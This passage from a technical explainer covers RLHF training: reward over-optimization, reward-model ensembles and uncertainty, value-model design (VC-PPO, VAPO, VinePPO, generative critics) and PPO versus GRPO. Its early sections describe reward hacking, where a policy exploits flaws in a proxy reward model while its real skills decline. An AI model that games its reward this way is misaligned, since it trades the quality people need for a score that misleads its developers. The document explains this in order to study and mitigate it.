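How soon the decline begins depends on the setup. Ivison and colleagues trained their DPO models for three passes over the data at a β of 0.01, and the models still gained several points on the best datasets. Their policy was larger, and they had tuned its settings beforehand.

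### Different skills peak at different times

Over-optimization can damage one skill while another is still improving, which a single quality score doesn't show. Ivison and colleagues trained their best PPO setup, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model, for three passes over the prompts instead of one.

| Benchmark | What happened over three passes |
|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, general requests | Kept rising |
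| GSM8K, mathematics | Peaked after one pass, then fell |
| IFEval, precise instructions | Peaked after about half a pass, then fell |
| MMLU, knowledge | Hardly changed |

A developer who tracked only AlpacaEval 2 would have kept training long after the model began to lose other skills. GPT-4 supplied the training preferences and also judged the benchmark, so AlpacaEval 2 is closer to the proxy score than to an independent check on that score.

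Lowering β had a similar effect. With the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, the policy's overall average dropped sharply as β decreased. With the 70B reward model, the average was much more stable, and it peaked at a β that was too low for the 13B model to give good results. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that policies can be optimized further against larger reward models before performance declines. AlpacaEval 2 was again the exception. Its score was highest at the lowest β tested, while the GSM8K score fell.

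Flaws in the reward model may not explain all of this loss. Ivison and colleagues mention the "alignment tax", a drop in abilities such as mathematics that earlier teams had seen after preference training. If the reward barely depends on arithmetic on the training prompts, the policy can lose some of that skill without exploiting any flaw in the reward model. Their curves don't show how much each cause contributes, though the gap between the 13B and 70B reward models at low β suggests the quality of the reward matters.

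### Staying closer to the start

The KL penalty is the standard protection, but Gao and colleagues found it surprisingly weak. They ran PPO with several penalty strengths and compared the policies at equal distances from the starting model. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but made no measurable difference to the gold score, so the proxy became more misleading. A stronger penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, which a developer could also achieve by ending the run early. Gao and colleagues caution that the result may be sensitive to other settings.

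β still matters, because in a run of fixed length it largely determines how far the policy moves from its starting point. Ivison and colleagues' results show how much this matters when the reward model is weak. But because the penalty acts like early stopping, it has the same main difficulty, which is knowing where to stop. IFEval and GSM8K scores peaked at different points in the same run, so any single stopping point leaves at least one of them below its peak.

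A developer can also collect new preferences as the policy changes, so that the reward model is trained on answers like those it has to score. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If the policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by b × d × log k. In the example with b = 0.40 and a peak at d = 4.48, four rounds would add about 2.5 points to the peak of 1.79. The calculation can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds. It also assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues didn't test either assumption in repeated training.

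### Several reward models at once

If reward models trained separately on the same preference pairs give an answer very different scores, those scores are probably unreliable. To account for this, PPO can use the lowest score from an ensemble of these models as the reward. Suppose three reward models score an ordinary answer 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a strange one 0.4, 0.6 and 2.5. The strange answer has the higher average, 1.17 against 1.0, even though the first two models score it lower. With the lowest score as the reward, the ordinary answer gets 0.9 and the strange one gets 0.4.

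An ensemble of reward models can't correct a mistake that all its members share. If the preference data favour long answers, every member will probably learn to favour them too. In 2023, Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles help against over-optimization, and Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

Ensembles also multiply the memory and computation needed for scoring, and their gains in accuracy can be small. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) includes an ensemble among its baselines. With the small model Gemma 2B and 40,000 training pairs, the ensemble raised accuracy on RewardBench from 64.5% to 65.2%. With 400,000 pairs, it lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 67.0%. These figures measure only how well the ensemble ranks stored answers, so it might still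 protect a policy during PPO better than they suggest.

### Rewards built from a few positive factors

Duan and colleagues instead changed how a single reward model computes its score. In an ordinary one, a small preference for length can hide anywhere among the head's thousands of positive and negative weights. Theirs first turns the hidden state into a list of factors, none of them negative, and then adds them up:

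$$r(x,y)=\sum_k \theta_k(x,y)\,\Phi_k$$

θ_k is how strongly factor k is present in this answer, and Φ_k is the weight that the factor has for all answers. The model represents both as probability distributions, which lets it express uncertainty, and training pulls most of them towards zero unless the preference data support a larger value. A factor that tracks length might have a strength of 3 in a long answer, but if its weight is 0.05 it adds only 0.15 to the score.

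On a test where the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, the method reduced the correlation between score and length to 0.123, from 0.488 for an ordinary reward model. With Gemma 2B and 40,000 pairs, RewardBench accuracy rose to 72.5%, compared with 65.2% for the ensemble. The method helped much less when the reward model was already good, raising the score of an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model from 93.1 to 93.6.

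Duan and colleagues then used this last reward model in PPO with two policies and scored them on eight benchmarks.

| Policy | Average before PPO | Average after PPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 67.5 | 75.0 | 7.5 |
| OpenRLHF Llama 3 8B SFT | 62.1 | 62.3 | 0.2 |

These averages come from the individual benchmark scores. The paper reports gains of 12.15 and 6.57 points because it uses lower starting averages, which don't match those scores.

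Even the average gain of 7.5 points is fragile, because most of it came from two of the eight benchmarks. The score on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, rose from 32.6 to 72.0, and the score on the reading test RACE rose from 66.5 to 83.3. The average gain on the other six was 0.6 points. Preference training rarely adds as much knowledge as the TriviaQA gain would suggest, so a change in how the policy formats its answers may explain much of that gain. With the second policy, four of the five competing methods had a higher average than the new reward model.

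Human judges gave it some support. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers, preferring the tuned Llama in 51% of their judgements and the original in 31%. But the original was the model before PPO, so an ordinary reward model might have produced a similar improvement.

### Rewards with a margin of error

A reward model can also give each answer an average score r and a standard deviation s, which represents how much people disagree about it. In this Gaussian reward model, the probability that a labeller prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

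$$p(y_1\succ y_2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is now the cumulative normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that preference pairs can't determine both numbers. Doubling every r and every s leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data fit a confident model and an uncertain one equally well.

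Their solution is to add two rough labels to each answer, showing whether it clears a low threshold for quality and whether it clears a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. An answer that clears the low one 97.7% of the time and the high one 50% of the time must have r = 1 and s = 1. If it cleared the low one only 84.1% of the time and the high one still 50% of the time, r would still be 1 but s would be 2. The labels came from an existing Skywork reward model or from DeepSeek-V4 acting as a judge.

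With a 3-billion-parameter Llama and 8,000 pairs, the new reward models scored between 78.4% and 82.1% on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% for a Gaussian model without the extra labels. Some of this improvement may come from the added information, because the baselines did not use the judgements of Skywork or DeepSeek.

Fang and colleagues repeated the proxy-and-gold design, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama as the policy and the 13-billion-parameter UltraRM as the gold model. Three of their baseline reward models did about equally well under best-of-N: the plain Gaussian model and two ordinary Bradley–Terry models, one trained on the majority's choice in each pair and the other on the share of annotators who chose each answer. Under PPO, the policies trained with the Gaussian and majority-label models soon got worse by the gold score. Fang and colleagues report no such decline for the model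 trained on shares, and the policies trained with their own reward models stayed stable and scored well throughout.

RewardBench would have favoured the wrong model here, since the model trained on majority labels had an accuracy of 75.9% and the one trained on annotator shares only 71.7%. Like Cohere's target probabilities, the shares favour a limited gap between the two answers' scores, about 0.4 if 60% of annotators prefer one answer. Smaller gaps have much the same effect as a higher β, which may account for part of the added stability.

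Developers can also use the standard deviation to penalize answers whose reward is uncertain. Fang and colleagues tried scoring each answer by a low quantile of its reward distribution instead of the average. At the 10% quantile the score is r − 1.28s, so the two answers in the threshold example, which have the same average, would score −0.28 and −1.56. Under best-of-N, lower quantiles selected answers with better gold scores.

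## How should a value model be designed?

A reward model scores a finished answer, while PPO's value model predicts the outcome of an unfinished one. Leaving out the KL penalty, the value it should predict is

$$V^{\pi}(s_t)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\,r(x,y)\mid s_t\,\big]$$

which is the average final reward over all the ways the policy π might complete the text s_t.

The right prediction therefore depends on the policy. Suppose an answer to the bread question so far reads "Bread rises because the yeast". The value should be high for a capable policy, which nearly always finishes this well, and lower for a weaker one that often goes on to say that the yeast melts. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that the value model predicts a value for every position in a single pass over the answer.

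General ability doesn't make up for a lack of information about the policy. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to read partial solutions that the policy, Qwen3-8B-Base, had written for mathematics problems and estimate how likely the policy was to succeed. GPT-5's typical error was about 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.36 when the prompt gave the policy's size and average success rate. An 8-billion-parameter value model trained on the policy's results had a typical error of 0.23.

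### Why a reward model can be a bad starting point

Developers usually start the value model from the reward model, though some start from the SFT model.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that the usual choice can fail badly. They ran PPO on mathematics problems that require a long chain of thought (CoT), thousands of tokens of written reasoning before the answer. Accuracy fell as soon as training began, and the answers became much shorter. The reward came from a program that checked only the final answer, so it did not favour short answers. The researchers traced the problem to the value model.

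A reward model is trained only on its score at the last token. It tends to give half-finished answers low scores because they are incomplete, and the scores rise as the answer fills out. If the policy usually ends up with a reward of 0.6, a value model should instead give about 0.6 from the start. The table shows what happens when the values rise during an answer with four positions, a final reward of 0.6 and no KL penalty.

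| Position | Predicted value | TD error | Advantage, λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | 1.14 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The early tokens get large advantages even though the policy did no better than usual. If these four positions made up a whole batch, whitening would subtract the average advantage of 0.58 and make the last two negative. Setting λ to 1 doesn't help, because the advantages before whitening are then 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.

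According to Yuan and colleagues, this bias towards early tokens makes the policy write less. The same values also reward stopping early. If the policy ended its answer at position 2 and still earned 0.6, the final token would have an advantage of 0.8, compared with 0 if the answer ended at position 4.

The same initialization worked for Ivison and colleagues, but they limited answers to 1,024 tokens and used a KL penalty, which Yuan and colleagues switched off. Either the shorter answers or the penalty could have limited the damage.

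### Pretraining and two values of λ

Yuan and colleagues' solution, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), begins by training the value model separately. A frozen policy generates answers, and the value model learns to predict the reward each answer receives. Policy training starts only after this.

In their runs, the value model's loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly. They interpret the fast drop as the predictions moving into the right range, and the slower one as the value model learning which tokens help. To see how much pretraining was enough, they trained policies for 100 steps with value models taken from different points in pretraining. The policies' accuracy on AIME was 20.6% with a value model pretrained for 50 steps, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspect the 150-step value model had overfitted. But the policy trained with it did about as well as the one trained with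 the 100-step value model on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and slightly better on Codeforces programming problems, so the evidence for stopping pretraining at 100 steps is weak.

VC-PPO also introduced decoupled GAE, which gives the value model its own λ. With λ = 0.95, the final reward's weight in the value model's training target shrinks with distance from the end, as it does in the advantages. At 200 tokens before the end, the weight is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so nearly all of the target comes from the value model's own later predictions (bootstrapping), which may be wrong too. VC-PPO therefore trains the value model with λ = 1, so that it learns from the actual reward at every position. The policy keeps a lower λ because its updates are more sensitive to noise.

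They tested these changes on Qwen2.5 32B, which they had first fine-tuned on a few dozen examples of the reasoning format. The table shows AIME accuracy with a context length of 8,000 tokens.

| Method | Value pretraining | λ, value model | λ, policy | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| VC-PPO | Yes | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | Yes | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | Yes | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9% |
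| VC-PPO | Yes | 1 | 1 | 29.4% |
| GRPO | | | | 35.8% |

Yuan and colleagues also report 29.4% for VC-PPO without separate values of λ. That run appears to use λ = 1 for both models, since its AIME and GPQA scores match the λ = 1 row (its Codeforces score differs). If so, it shows how much the policy gains from a λ slightly below 1, but not what happens when a pretrained value model is trained with λ = 0.95. No run removes only the value model's pretraining, so the table doesn't show how much of the rise from 5.6% came from pretraining.

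*VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, reports the missing runs. VAPO makes seven changes to PPO, including the two from VC-PPO, and the developers removed them one at a time. The full method scored 60 on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5 32B, compared with 5 for plain PPO. Without value pretraining it scored 11, and without separate values of λ it scored 33. The score of 11 shows that the other six changes can't make up for a badly initialized value model. The seven drops add up to more than twice the total gain, so they don't measure each change's share of the improvement.

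VAPO's value model starts from a reward model and trains for 50 steps before the policy does. Some of that training may only undo the bad start. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) started the value model from a copy of the policy with a random new output layer and pretrained it for just 20 steps. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) saw no benefit from pretraining in a small test and used 15 iterations in larger ones. These experiments used different models and tasks, and none compares a reward-model start with an SFT start with the same amount of pretraining. For long answers, the safest choice on this evidence is to pretrain the value model from either start and check its predictions before training the policy.

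### Matching λ to the length of the answer

Reasoning models may write 100 tokens for one problem and 8,000 for the next, and the same λ has very different effects on the two. *VAPO* therefore sets the policy's λ separately for each answer, based on its length l:

$$\lambda = 1-\frac{1}{\alpha\, l}$$

The GAE weights on successive TD errors add up to about 1/(1 − λ), which is roughly the number of tokens ahead that affect an advantage estimate. A fixed λ of 0.95 gives 20 tokens, however long the answer is. VAPO's formula gives αl tokens, where l is the answer's length, and VAPO sets α to 0.05, or 5% of the answer.

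| Answer length | λ in VAPO | Tokens ahead in VAPO | Tokens ahead at λ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 5 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 50 | 20 |
| 8,000 | 0.9975 | 400 | 20 |

When the developers went back to a fixed λ, the AIME score fell from 60 to 45.

Even so, the final reward has almost no direct effect on the beginning of a long answer. Its weight at the first token is about e^(−1/α) whatever the answer's length, or about two billionths with VAPO's α of 0.05. The training signal for VAPO's early tokens therefore comes almost entirely from the value model, which helps explain why pretraining that model poorly does so much harm. Qi and colleagues use the same formula with an α of 0.4, which raises the weight to about 8%. In their small test, a fixed λ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on AIME 2025 soon began to fall. A λ of 1 avoided this fall but made training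 slower. The length-based λ gave the best compromise.

Very small changes in λ can matter. Venkatraman and colleagues compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.999888 on answers of up to 8,192 tokens. The lower setting still gives the final reward a weight of 40% at the first token of the longest answers, and it clearly improved training in runs averaged over two seeds. A developer who tried only 0.95 and 1 would have missed this improvement. Venkatraman and colleagues say the DeepSeek-R1 report compares only those two settings.

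### Checking the predictions against the truth

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) measured how accurate value models are. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B with PPO on MATH, a set of competition problems. To estimate the true value of a partial solution, they had the policy finish it 256 times and counted how often it reached the correct answer.

The value model was often inaccurate, even though the usual check, explained variance, showed no problem. Explained variance is the share of the variation in rewards that the predictions account for, and it was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the tasks. The share of predictions within 0.05 of the true value rose only gradually to 65%, and the value model often gave high values to partial solutions that almost never led to a correct answer. Another test compared five possible next steps sampled from the same point. For most of training,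 the value model picked the best one only slightly more often than the one time in five expected by chance.

These results are compatible. A value model can explain much of the variation by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. PPO also requires it to distinguish better steps from worse ones on the same problem, and the differences between steps are usually small because most reasoning steps barely change the chance of success.

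The predictions also got worse towards the end of a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues think the value model memorizes openings, which resemble those it saw in training, and generalizes poorly to the more varied steps that follow.

VinePPO replaces the value model with extra sampling. Before each reasoning step, the current policy generates nine continuations, and their average reward is the value estimate. If six of the nine continuations sampled before a step succeed and eight of the nine sampled after it succeed, every token in the step gets an advantage of 8/9 − 6/9, or 0.22. The estimates are correct on average but noisy, with a standard error of up to 0.17.

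By the same 0.05 criterion, 70–90% of VinePPO's values were correct. That figure makes the method look slightly better than it is. An average of nine results of 0 or 1 is always a multiple of one ninth, so it can't come within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5. Much of the accuracy must come from points where the policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails. But those points matter too, and the ordinary value model often misjudged them.

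VinePPO beat PPO on MATH and on the easier GSM8K, with both DeepSeekMath 7B and the 1.1-billion-parameter RhoMath. The two methods differed only in how they estimated values, so this is good evidence that better values lead to a better policy. Each VinePPO iteration took up to twice as long as a PPO iteration with the larger model and up to five times as long with the smaller one. But VinePPO needed fewer iterations, so it reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took with the larger model and one third with the smaller one. It also saved the 112 gigabytes of memory that a 7-billion-parameter value model and its optimizer use.

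The extra sampling takes more computation as answers get longer, because a longer answer has more steps and each continuation is longer. Shan and colleagues estimate that VinePPO needs 4.3 times as much computation per iteration as PPO when answers average 2,048 tokens and it samples four continuations from each point.

### Value models that reason before they predict

An ordinary value model does a fixed amount of computation at each position. Shan and colleagues suspect that this is too little. They cite proofs that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, some value functions need more sequential computation than a transformer can do in one pass. The proofs use specially constructed families of problems, so they don't show that judging a partial solution to a mathematics problem requires that much.

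Their experiments fit the idea, though. They froze Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy and trained value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success. They did ten runs at each size. Larger value models were hardly more accurate than smaller ones, and results varied a lot between runs of the same size.

One design is a generative critic, a value model that writes out its reasoning and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward. To limit computation, the critic scores the answer once per segment of about 120 tokens rather than at every token.

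The critic first learns from examples of GPT-5's reasoning and then from reinforcement learning. If the policy's answer earns a reward of r and the critic predicted v̂, the critic's own reward is

$$1-(r-\hat v)^2$$

A prediction of 0.7 receives a reward of 0.91 if the answer is correct and 0.51 if it is wrong. The critic's average reward is highest when it predicts the true chance of success. The GPT-5 examples mainly keep the length of the critic's reasoning stable. Its mean squared error was 0.051 with them and 0.056 without them.

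The generative critic was more accurate at every size, and larger versions were more accurate than smaller ones. It was also better at choosing between possible next segments. The table shows how often each kind of value model gave its highest value to the best candidate.

| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary value model | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
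| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Shan and colleagues pretrained the ordinary value models as in VC-PPO, so pretraining evidently doesn't fix the poor ranking that Kazemnejad and colleagues found.

The effect on the policy was much smaller. After training with the generative critic, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4%, 50.9% and 51.2% in three VC-PPO runs with ordinary value models. Shan and colleagues report only one run with the generative critic. Nearly all of its lead over the VC-PPO average comes from two benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

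They estimate that each iteration with the generative critic takes 2.1 times as much compute as a PPO iteration. Judging a 4,000-token answer at ten points instead of 33 would reduce this to about 1.3 times, but they only calculated this saving and did not test how judging at fewer points affects the policy.

### Showing the value model the solution

Developers discard the value model after training, so its input can include information that the policy will never have. For example, a value model given only a half-filled Sudoku grid has to solve much of the puzzle to determine whether the grid can still be completed. If the input also includes the finished grid, the model only has to compare the two grids.

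Venkatraman and colleagues call this a privileged value function. Extra information can make the predictions more accurate without changing what the policy is trained to do. With λ at 1, a token's advantage is the reward minus the prediction b, and for any b that doesn't depend on which token the policy picks,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\,\big]=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_{y_t}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)=0$$

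Subtracting a value model's estimate, b, from the reward does not change the average update, provided b does not depend on the token being scored. The probabilities of all possible tokens add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and subtracting b changes only the noise in the update. The value model can therefore see a reference solution or other answers to the same prompt, but not the part of the current answer that comes after the token, because that part depends on the token.

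They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on three kinds of task, with two or three runs per setting.

| Task | What the value model also sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym, short logic and reasoning problems | The correct answer | Small gain over an ordinary value model |
| CodeIO, predicting a program's input or output | Three other answers and their rewards | Beats GRPO's group average, which the ordinary value model doesn't |
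| Sudoku, one cell per turn | The solved grid | Largest gain |

These comparisons use the reward on the training tasks, so they can't show whether the policy is overfitting. Qi and colleagues checked for overfitting by also measuring accuracy on AIME 2025. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on 1,460 problems and gave the value model the reference answers, AIME accuracy rose faster at first than without them but began to fall sooner. With about 40,300 problems, the reference answers improved both training and AIME accuracy. Full official solutions also helped somewhat, even though only 7,300 of the problems had them.

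A more accurate value model doesn't always produce a better policy. In another test by Qi and colleagues, a language model graded open-ended answers against a rubric. Giving the value model the rubric raised its explained variance but didn't improve the policy. They suggest the task may have been too easy for the extra accuracy to matter.

When there is no reference solution, the value model can be given other answers to the prompt instead. *Privy to the Foil* (2026) does this with answers that a checker has already marked. With Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, this gave higher explained variance and better mathematics results than a value model given only the current answer. But it requires several answers to each prompt, so it loses one advantage of using a value model, that PPO can learn from a single answer.

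### Falling back on the group average

A value model is least reliable early in training, when its errors can also do lasting harm. Venkatraman and colleagues designed TETHER to limit the damage by mixing two estimates:

$$b_t=(1-\rho)\,\bar R+\rho\,V(s_t)$$

Here R̄ is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. If R̄ is 0.5, the value model predicts 0.8 and ρ is 0.25, then b is 0.575, and a correct answer with a reward of 1 gets an advantage of 0.425 at that token. ρ starts at 0, so the value model has no effect at first. After each batch, the program finds the ρ that would have best predicted the rewards and moves the current ρ slightly towards it. It uses the new ρ only from the next batch on, because otherwise b would depend on the rewards it is subtracted from.

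TETHER did better than an ordinary value model on all four tasks. Compared with using only the group average, it was better on Reasoning Gym and formal proofs, about equal on CodeIO and worse on Sudoku. ρ rose highest on Sudoku, which means the value model eventually predicted rewards well there. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the ordinary value model did badly on this task because its poor early predictions had already held the policy back.

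### Keeping the values in range

The output layer of a value model can normally produce any number. If rewards are either 0 or 1, the average reward cannot exceed 1, but the model can still predict 1.4. At λ = 1, a correct answer then gets an advantage of 1 − 1.4 = −0.4, so PPO makes that answer less likely.

Qi and colleagues prevent this by passing the raw output z through a function that keeps it between the lowest and highest possible rewards:

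$$V=R_{\min}+(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\left(\frac12+\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\right)$$

In this formula π is the number 3.14159. With rewards from 0 to 1, a z of 0 becomes 0.5, a z of 1 becomes 0.75 and a z of 10 becomes 0.97. The formula works only if the developer knows the range of the reward. The range is easy to know when a program marks answers right or wrong, but harder with a reward model trained on preference pairs.

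The limit is one part of their recipe, Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO). They developed it on the 1,460 problems. The starting model could already solve all of these at least some of the time, so a sound method should reach a training reward close to 1. Plain PPO collapsed even with λ at 1. Training became stable when they limited the change in each token's probability instead of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. PPO's usual limit of 1.2 on that ratio stops a token's probability from rising from 0.001 to 0.002 but allows a rise from 0.8 to 0.95, which changes what the policy writes much more.

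They then lowered the policy's λ to 0.99, which made training unstable again, and used this setup to stress-test the value model. Keeping the values in range restored stability. Training the value model on the final reward instead of a bootstrapped target made learning faster and steadier. With the bootstrapped target, explained variance had quickly approached 1 while the policy was still unstable, because the value model was largely predicting its own earlier predictions. Explained variance is therefore useful only when measured against the actual rewards.

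BPCO also drops advantage whitening. Once the policy solves almost every problem, most advantages are close to zero and the updates should become small. Whitening scales the advantages back up, so 0.01 and −0.01 could become 1 and −1, and the policy keeps changing in response to noise. In the small test, removing whitening left the training reward about the same and improved accuracy on AIME 2025. With 40,300 problems, removing whitening helped only modestly, whereas removing the limit on the values slowed learning and lowered AIME accuracy.

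Qi and colleagues also compared BPCO with a strong baseline that already used separate λs and a length-based λ for the policy. The baseline differed from BPCO only in that it didn't limit the values and it whitened the advantages. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters of which about 3 billion are active for each token, the baseline stopped improving on AIME 2025 after about 100 steps, while BPCO reached a substantially higher accuracy. Limiting the values and leaving the advantages unwhitened adds almost no computation, so both changes are easy to try before a design that needs more.

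### Smaller, partly frozen and coarser value models

The results of Shan and colleagues suggest that making the value model as large as the policy often wastes memory, since ordinary value models with 0.6 billion parameters were about as accurate as those with 14 billion. Asymmetric PPO, a 2025 method, uses such small value models. *Privy to the Foil* also reports that its method still outperformed the alternatives when the value model was smaller than the policy. Generative critics, however, did become more accurate with size.

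Freezing the whole value model after pretraining would save more, but its predictions would become outdated as the policy improved. If a policy's success rate on a problem rose from 30% to 70%, a frozen value model would keep predicting about 30%, so even ordinary answers would seem better than expected. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest pretraining on answers from many policies, so that the value model adapts more easily and developers can reuse it in later runs, but they haven't tested this on language models. Qi and colleagues describe SAO, which freezes only the attention layers and updates the rest of the value model more often than usual to keep up with the policy.

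Value models can also predict less often than once per token. VinePPO estimates one value per reasoning step, and the generative critic judges one segment at a time. For a policy that uses tools, a natural unit may be a turn, such as one search or one command. Predicting once per turn shortens the chain of predictions between an early decision and the final reward. With a λ of 0.95, the reward keeps 36% of its weight over 20 turns, compared with almost none over several thousand tokens. The drawback is that every token in a turn gets the same credit, including any mistake in an otherwise useful command.

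## Is a value model worth its cost?

A value model takes up memory and needs careful preparation, and methods such as GRPO don't use one. On current evidence, a value model helps most when answers take a lot of compute to generate and each update uses few of them. Much of its advantage disappears with large batches.

### Using other answers as the baseline

Two common methods replace the value model with other answers to the same prompt. RLOO compares an answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same prompt. GRPO compares it with the average for the whole group, including the answer itself. For K answers with rewards R₁ to R_K, the advantages are

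$$A_i^{\mathrm{RLOO}}=R_i-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j,\qquad A_i^{\mathrm{GRPO}}=R_i-\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}R_j$$

Suppose the policy writes four solutions to a mathematics problem, and the first and last are correct.

| Answer | Reward | Average of the others | RLOO advantage | Group average | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
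| 3 | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Venkatraman and colleagues point out that GRPO's advantage is always (K − 1)/K times RLOO's, which is three quarters here, where K = 4. Both methods therefore push the policy in the same direction.

The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In this group the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages become 1 and −1. If only one of the four answers were correct, the division would raise that answer's advantage from 0.75 to 1.73. The division therefore gives extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

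Every token of an answer gets the same advantage. If the first answer has 500 tokens, each gets 0.5, including any from a false start that the policy later corrected. Each token of the second answer gets −0.5, even if the only mistake is in its last line. Sound steps turn up more often in correct answers, so these errors tend to cancel out, but only over many groups. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

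Dropping the value model saves memory and the computation needed to pretrain and update that model. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, say that a value model essentially doubles the memory footprint of training. But if the developer instead compares groups of eight answers to the same prompt, a batch of 128 answers covers only 16 prompts, whereas PPO could cover 128 with one answer each.

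### Noise and tilt

Each update follows an estimate of the policy gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the average reward fastest. The estimate is noisy because it depends on which answers the policy happened to write, but a larger batch reduces this noise. It can also be biased, meaning it points in a somewhat wrong direction on average, whatever the batch size.

A value model usually lowers the noise, but when λ is below 1 its errors can tilt the estimate.

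Wei and colleagues express the trade-off through the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(\hat g_B,\,g)\big]\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Here g is the true gradient and ĝ_B is the estimate from a batch of B answers. The alignment c is the cosine between g and the average estimate, so a tilt makes c smaller than 1. The noise scale ν is the variance of an estimate from one answer, divided by the squared length of the average estimate. As B grows, the noise term ν/B shrinks towards zero, and the cosine between g and ĝ_B approaches c but can't exceed it. The formula leaves out the gradient's length because it has little effect on the updates made by popular optimizers such as AdamW.

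The table applies the formula to three methods with invented values of c and ν.

| Batch size | PPO, heavy bootstrapping (c = 0.80, ν = 200) | PPO, light bootstrapping (c = 0.95, ν = 400) | GRPO (c = 1, ν = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| 256 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| 4,096 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 65,536 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Setting the formulas for PPO and GRPO equal gives the batch size at which GRPO catches up:

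$$B^*=\frac{c_{\mathrm{PPO}}^2\,\nu_{\mathrm{GRPO}}-c_{\mathrm{GRPO}}^2\,\nu_{\mathrm{PPO}}}{c_{\mathrm{GRPO}}^2-c_{\mathrm{PPO}}^2}$$

With these numbers, GRPO overtakes heavily bootstrapped PPO at about 1,200 answers and lightly bootstrapped PPO at about 5,200.

Longer tasks can push this point further out. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, the variance of a simple gradient estimate can grow in proportion to the number of actions, because the estimate uses one reward for all of them. Wei and colleagues measured this in two simulated control tasks, estimating the true gradient from about two million attempts. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated robot learns to run, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 for episodes of five actions to 4,032 for episodes of 200.

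The formula's predictions for HalfCheetah typically fell within 0.003 of the measured cosine. PPO had the lower alignment at every checkpoint compared, from update 500 onwards, but it had the lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons, so a value model doesn't always reduce noise. This explanation was tested only on the control tasks, and language-model training departs from its assumptions, for instance by using answers from a slightly older version of the model.

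### Comparing PPO and GRPO at different batch sizes

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* covers more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Within each setting, PPO and GRPO started from the same policy and used the same policy objective and number of answers per update. PPO sampled one answer per prompt and GRPO up to 16.

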